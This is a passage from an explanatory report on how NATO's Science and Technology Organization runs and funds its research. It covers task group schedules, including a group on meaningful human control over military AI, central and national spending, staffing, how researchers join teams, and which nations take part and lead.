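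But the exploratory team has less than a year to prepare its proposal. If the team misses the spring 2025 meeting, the proposal is delayed until autumn, the task group starts around the beginning of 2026, and the report will probably not appear before 2029. A real task group on trust in autonomous and AI systems, SCI-369, had a start date in January 2025, and the Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists it as running until 2028.

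### HFM-330, on human control over AI

HFM-330 took much longer than the imaginary group. It dealt with "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real influence over what an AI-based system does, especially when it may use force. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, took up the subject first and existed by October 2019. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (van Diggelen, 2019) illustrates the problem with an attack on a warship by a swarm of small, fast boats. The crew has little time and too much information, and the decision to fire is an ethical one. Some people conclude that only an autonomous system can react fast enough, while others want to ban such weapons.

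Van Diggelen listed six organisations under the exploratory team's name: the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, TNO from the Netherlands, Dstl from Britain, Fraunhofer from Germany and FOI from Sweden. Without Sweden, which joined NATO only in 2024, the list covers four NATO nations, the minimum for a task group. Van Diggelen works at TNO and says in a later research summary that he chairs several NATO groups on meaningful human control, so he probably led HFM-330 too.

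The task group worked for about four years, according to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO symposium paper that builds on the group's results. That is a year over the normal limit. The group was still active in the 2024 programme, so it probably began in 2020 or 2021.

The final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). That was more than six years after the exploratory team was at work.

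The report classifies human control by when people exercise it, who exercises it, and whether it is direct or indirect. People may control a system while it is operating or beforehand by setting limits, and control may lie with one person or be spread among several. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group's report describes meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not a simple property of a machine. It found broad agreement that human control is necessary but different views of what this means in practice.

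The long schedule is especially a problem for research on AI. The report has a section on generative AI, which had little military importance when the exploratory team was working in 2019, so the group must have widened its subject later. Work on general questions about who controls a system, and when, stays relevant longer than an assessment of specific models. A proposer who wants to assess specific models should probably choose a shorter activity or publish parts of the work before the final report.

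Other researchers used HFM-330's work before its report came out. The symposium paper draws on it to discuss how designers and commanders should divide tasks between people and AI over a system's whole life. Stronger evidence of influence would be a defence ministry changing a requirement or a training course because of the report, but it is early to expect that less than a year after its release.

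### SAS-210, a study of a committee's own procedures

The STO also has a task group, SAS-210, studying the strategy, procedures and structure of one of its own committees, the SAS panel. MSB lists the group as running from 2025 to 2027, so its final report is not due yet. In July 2026, partway through the study, the reform turned the panel into the committee for Systems, Analysis and Concepts. Findings about the old panel's structure may therefore be mostly of historical interest, but findings about how it selected and supervised projects could still help the new committee.

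## Who pays and who does the work

The nations pay for almost all the research in the collaborative programme. Each nation covers the salaries, laboratory costs and travel of the people it sends. NATO's common budget, to which all the nations contribute, pays mainly for the Collaboration Support Office (CSO).

### How much the nations spend

*Sustaining NATO Technological Advantage*, an STO leaflet from about 2020, puts national spending on the programme at an estimated €500 million a year and NATO's at €6.6 million, a ratio of about 76 to 1.

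The €500 million is a rough estimate. Nations contribute mostly in kind, by supplying people, equipment and test sites, so the STO has no invoices to add up. The leaflet gives no method for the estimate. The total depends heavily on whether a country counts only the hours its scientists spend on NATO work or also the national research they bring to it. Divided among the 6,000 scientists and engineers in the leaflet, €500 million comes to about €83,000 each per year. That may be close to the cost of a full-time researcher, but most participants have other work to do, so the estimate probably includes a good deal of research that the nations would have paid for anyway.

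NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* gives a later, lower figure of around €300 million for more than 300 activities, or roughly €1 million each. But this value is cumulative, while the leaflet's estimate was annual. If the €300 million covers the whole life of activities that last up to three years, the yearly amount may be nearer €100 million. The CSO spent €8.0 million in 2023, so the ratio to its spending was about 38 to 1 using €300 million and 13 to 1 using €100 million. The nations haven't necessarily cut their spending, since the STO may have counted differently.

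The central cost is much better documented, because NATO publishes the STO's audited accounts. According to NATO, the CSO spent €10.0 million in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023. Its staff cost €5.7 million. Contractors and supplies cost €4.2 million, 60 per cent more than in 2023. About 400 activities were in progress, so the CSO cost roughly €25,000 per activity. The Chief Scientist's office spent a further €6.9 million. The International Board of Auditors for NATO gave an unqualified opinion and made no new criticisms.

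Even so, the accounts understate what the central offices cost. They leave out the value of the military staff nations lend, and host countries generally provide the buildings free or for a nominal charge. The accounts also exclude what nations spend on research, so the auditors' opinion doesn't cover the €500 million or the €300 million.

### Who pays for a meeting

The most detailed rules on meetings date from 2011, when NATO RTO set them out for new members. The host nation paid the largest share of a meeting's costs. It arranged the rooms, security and local transport, and it could not charge participants for rooms, technical visits or registration. The office near Paris contributed mainly staff. Participants, or in practice their employers, paid for travel, hotels, meals and coffee breaks. Each year the office told the national coordinators the highest hotel price hosts should offer,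 which was 60 per cent of NATO's daily allowance.

Hosting was also voluntary. Before the Board's spring session, coordinators could say how many events their country could afford to host the following year. The office then tried to share the meetings out fairly, allowing for each country's economic strength. NATO STO's 2024 calendar for the committees listed 14 regular meetings in ten countries. Germany was to host three, the Netherlands and Norway two each, and the United States, Britain and France none. To attend both AVT meetings, a member had to travel to Ottawa in May and Koblenz in October.

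The basic rule still held in 2024, when VTÚSP told Czech researchers that joining an activity was free but that NATO reimbursed their costs only in exceptional cases. It also warned them that the STO is not a grant organisation. Scientists who need a grant may be able to get one from a separate NATO programme, *Science for Peace and Security*, which funds cooperation between scientists on security problems.

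### Exceptions to the rule

The Consultant and Exchange Programme was one of two ways NATO money could reach researchers in 2011. Board members, committees and teams could ask for a paid consultant, for example to teach in a lecture series. The consultant first needed permission from the authorities in their home country, and the office near Paris then issued a contract.

The other was a support programme for 13 nations: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. It paid travel costs and daily allowances so that their committee members and experts could attend meetings. It also funded support projects. A researcher in a listed country had to find a partner in another NATO nation and agree on a project that would improve the listed country's technical ability. The committee checked the project's technical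 value, and the partner's government had to consent. NATO paid for travel and could also pay for hardware or software worth up to 25 per cent of the project's cost.

Support projects still existed in January 2024, four under AVT and one under SAS. VTÚSP's reference to exceptional cases suggests that some travel support has also survived. Neither confirms that the old list of countries or the 25 per cent cap still applies. The 2024 definition of a support project mentions only help from other nations.

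It is less clear what has happened to the consultant programme. The STO spent €1.3 million on consultants in 2024, but this total includes spending by the maritime centre and the Chief Scientist's office. A researcher in one of the 13 countries should ask the national coordinator what is available before counting on any of this money.

### The staff of the CSO

An older call for papers from NATO STO lists about 35 NATO civilians at the CSO, plus 15 military and civilian staff on limited-term loan from member nations. At the end of 2024 the office had 52 authorised posts, 41 civilian and 11 military, with 50 of them filled. Its size has therefore changed little, although the programme grew from just over 300 activities in 2023 to about 460 in mid-2026. If the number of posts has stayed the same since 2024, there are now about nine activities per post.

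The committees' executive officers are often on loan from their countries. In 2024 AVT's was German, and HFM's was a Dutch lieutenant colonel. Lent staff cost NATO little and know their own country's laboratories, but they presumably leave soon after they have learned the job. In 2026 the CSO advertised for an executive officer for the new Kinetic Effects committee, so it may be recruiting for some of these posts itself.

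The reform has also brought temporary civilian posts. NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air)* (2026) offers a three-year contract linked to a project, with basic pay starting at €9,315 a month, free of income tax. Candidates need at least five years' experience in the military field concerned and another five in multinational defence research. The contract ends automatically, so someone who starts in October 2026 will leave in autumn 2029 unless NATO finds a new basis for the post. Coordination between researchers and military planners takes a long time to show results, so three years may be too short to judge whether it works.

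### How to join a team

Researchers can join a team only if a nation appoints them. In 2011, that nation's voting member on the committee or the Board made the appointment.

A researcher who wants to join a team first contacts the national coordinator or the committee's office, as with a proposal. The coordinator can explain what the country already does in the STO and put the researcher in touch with its committee members. Belgian researchers then apply through an online application called APPOINT, according to dirs.be. In 2011 the coordinator's duties included enrolment, appointment letters, clearances and travel funding, so it makes sense to raise all four at the start.

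APPOINT offers the roles of chair, active member and passive observer. The observer role may suit someone whose employer will pay for a trip or two but not for months of research. APPOINT is only for teams, and anyone who wants a committee seat must go through the national coordinator.

VTÚSP gives further details of activities labelled NATO Restricted or higher only to organisations that hold a security clearance. A university without one may therefore learn little more than a team's title, which is hardly enough to decide whether to join.

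Industry and universities can both take part. VTÚSP recommends the activities to doctoral students whose dissertations are on similar subjects. A student gets access to foreign experts and perhaps to their data, but still needs a university or ministry to pay for travel. A company has to decide how much of its knowledge to share with a team that may include competitors.

**Partner nations.** NATO STO's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (2021 CPoW Report)* counted about 6,000 experts in 2020 from 29 NATO nations and 48 partner nations. Access depends on the activity and on the partner's status. In 2023 the "enhanced opportunity partners" had the widest access. The STO's participation figures list Australia, Finland, Japan and Sweden in this group. Of the 23 workshops and specialists' meetings in that year's programme, 22 were open to enhanced opportunity partners, ten to members of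 the Partnership for Peace (NATO's programme for other countries in Europe and Central Asia) and five to NATO's global partners. A few were also open to specific countries, such as Singapore or South Africa.

According to the older call for papers, about 75 per cent of new activities were open to the Partnership for Peace and 50 per cent to global partners, higher shares than in the 2023 count. Access may have narrowed since, but the figures are hard to compare because the older ones cover all new activities and the 2023 count covers only two kinds of meeting.

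Partner status can also bring influence over policy. Ukraine's privileged position in the STO allowed specialists from its defence ministry to help develop NATO's new science and technology strategy, according to Petriv's *Ukrainian Defense Experts Join NATO’s Science and Technology Strategy*.

### Which nations take part and lead

The 2023 programme shows how many people from each country took part, in how many activities, and how many held leadership roles. The table lists the ten countries with the most people. Sweden was still a partner at the time.

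| Country | People | Activities | People in leadership roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 711 | 198 | 88 |
| United Kingdom | 492 | 190 | 46 |
| Germany | 433 | 210 | 48 |
| Turkey | 303 | 113 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 275 | 167 | 37 |
| Canada | 247 | 151 | 51 |
| Italy | 220 | 110 | 14 |
| France | 202 | 106 | 9 |
| Sweden | 156 | 98 | 9 |
| Norway | 139 | 104 | 13 |

The full list totals 3,854 people, well below the 5,000 that the STO usually gives. It covers only NATO members and the four enhanced partners, which may explain part of the gap. The 2024 programme has no such table, so these figures are rather old and predate Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

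Leadership is much more concentrated than participation. The United States, Canada, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands supplied 56 per cent of the people but held 270 of the 350 leadership roles (77 per cent). Thirteen of the 30 NATO nations held none, and three of those (Iceland, Montenegro and North Macedonia) had nobody in the programme.

A country's size explains only part of this. About one Canadian participant in five had a leadership role, compared with one in eight Americans and one in 43 Turks. France, which has a large defence industry and hosts the CSO, had only nine leaders among 202 participants. Norway had more leaders than France, Spain or Poland. Leading a team takes staff time and a three-year budget, which some governments seem more willing to provide than others. Turkey's frequent changes of committee representatives may partly explain its low share of leaders.

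### What follows from this way of paying

The low central cost is well documented, but how much the nations save by working together is harder to establish. NATO STO's 2023 programme includes one good example. One nation wanted to know how to keep military vehicles moving on different kinds of ground, and 14 others were already working on the problem or planned to. A team of 53 scientists and engineers spent three years developing the Next-Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model, a shared computer model that predicts how a vehicle will behave on a given terrain. Each country paid for its own people and got the use of the whole model. The STO chose this case to promote the programme, so the average task group probably saves its members less.

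Supporters of the model can also argue that a nation that pays for its own scientists will take the results seriously. Committees do ask nations to commit resources before preparatory work starts, but the effect on how nations use the results is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The STO has just created the Capability Coordination Groups to get more of its research into use, which suggests that paying for research isn't enough to ensure that nations use it.

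Participation also depends on travel money. In 2011 NATO RTO told nations to make sure their committee members had travel funds and enough time for their duties, and it ran the support programme for countries that needed help. It is fairly safe to infer that when a ministry freezes travel, its scientists miss meetings, and the CSO has no general fund to replace the money. Video calls can help an unclassified group, but they are a poor substitute for a joint trial or a classified discussion.

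There is less evidence on the scientists' time. They work for national employers, who can give them other tasks at any time, and they have no contract with their team. The STO has a programme to attract early-career scientists and make its network more resilient, so it evidently sees some risk of losing people. The published figures don't show how many participants leave before their team finishes.

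The most active nations probably shape the programme, since each topic needs a leader and they supply most of the leaders. The figures show which nations lead, but not who chose the subjects or whether a smaller country wanted something different. The four-nation rule and the veto limit the influence of the larger nations, but a veto can only stop research. A small country that wants work on its own problem, such as winter conditions on the Baltic coast, still has to persuade three others to spend money on it.
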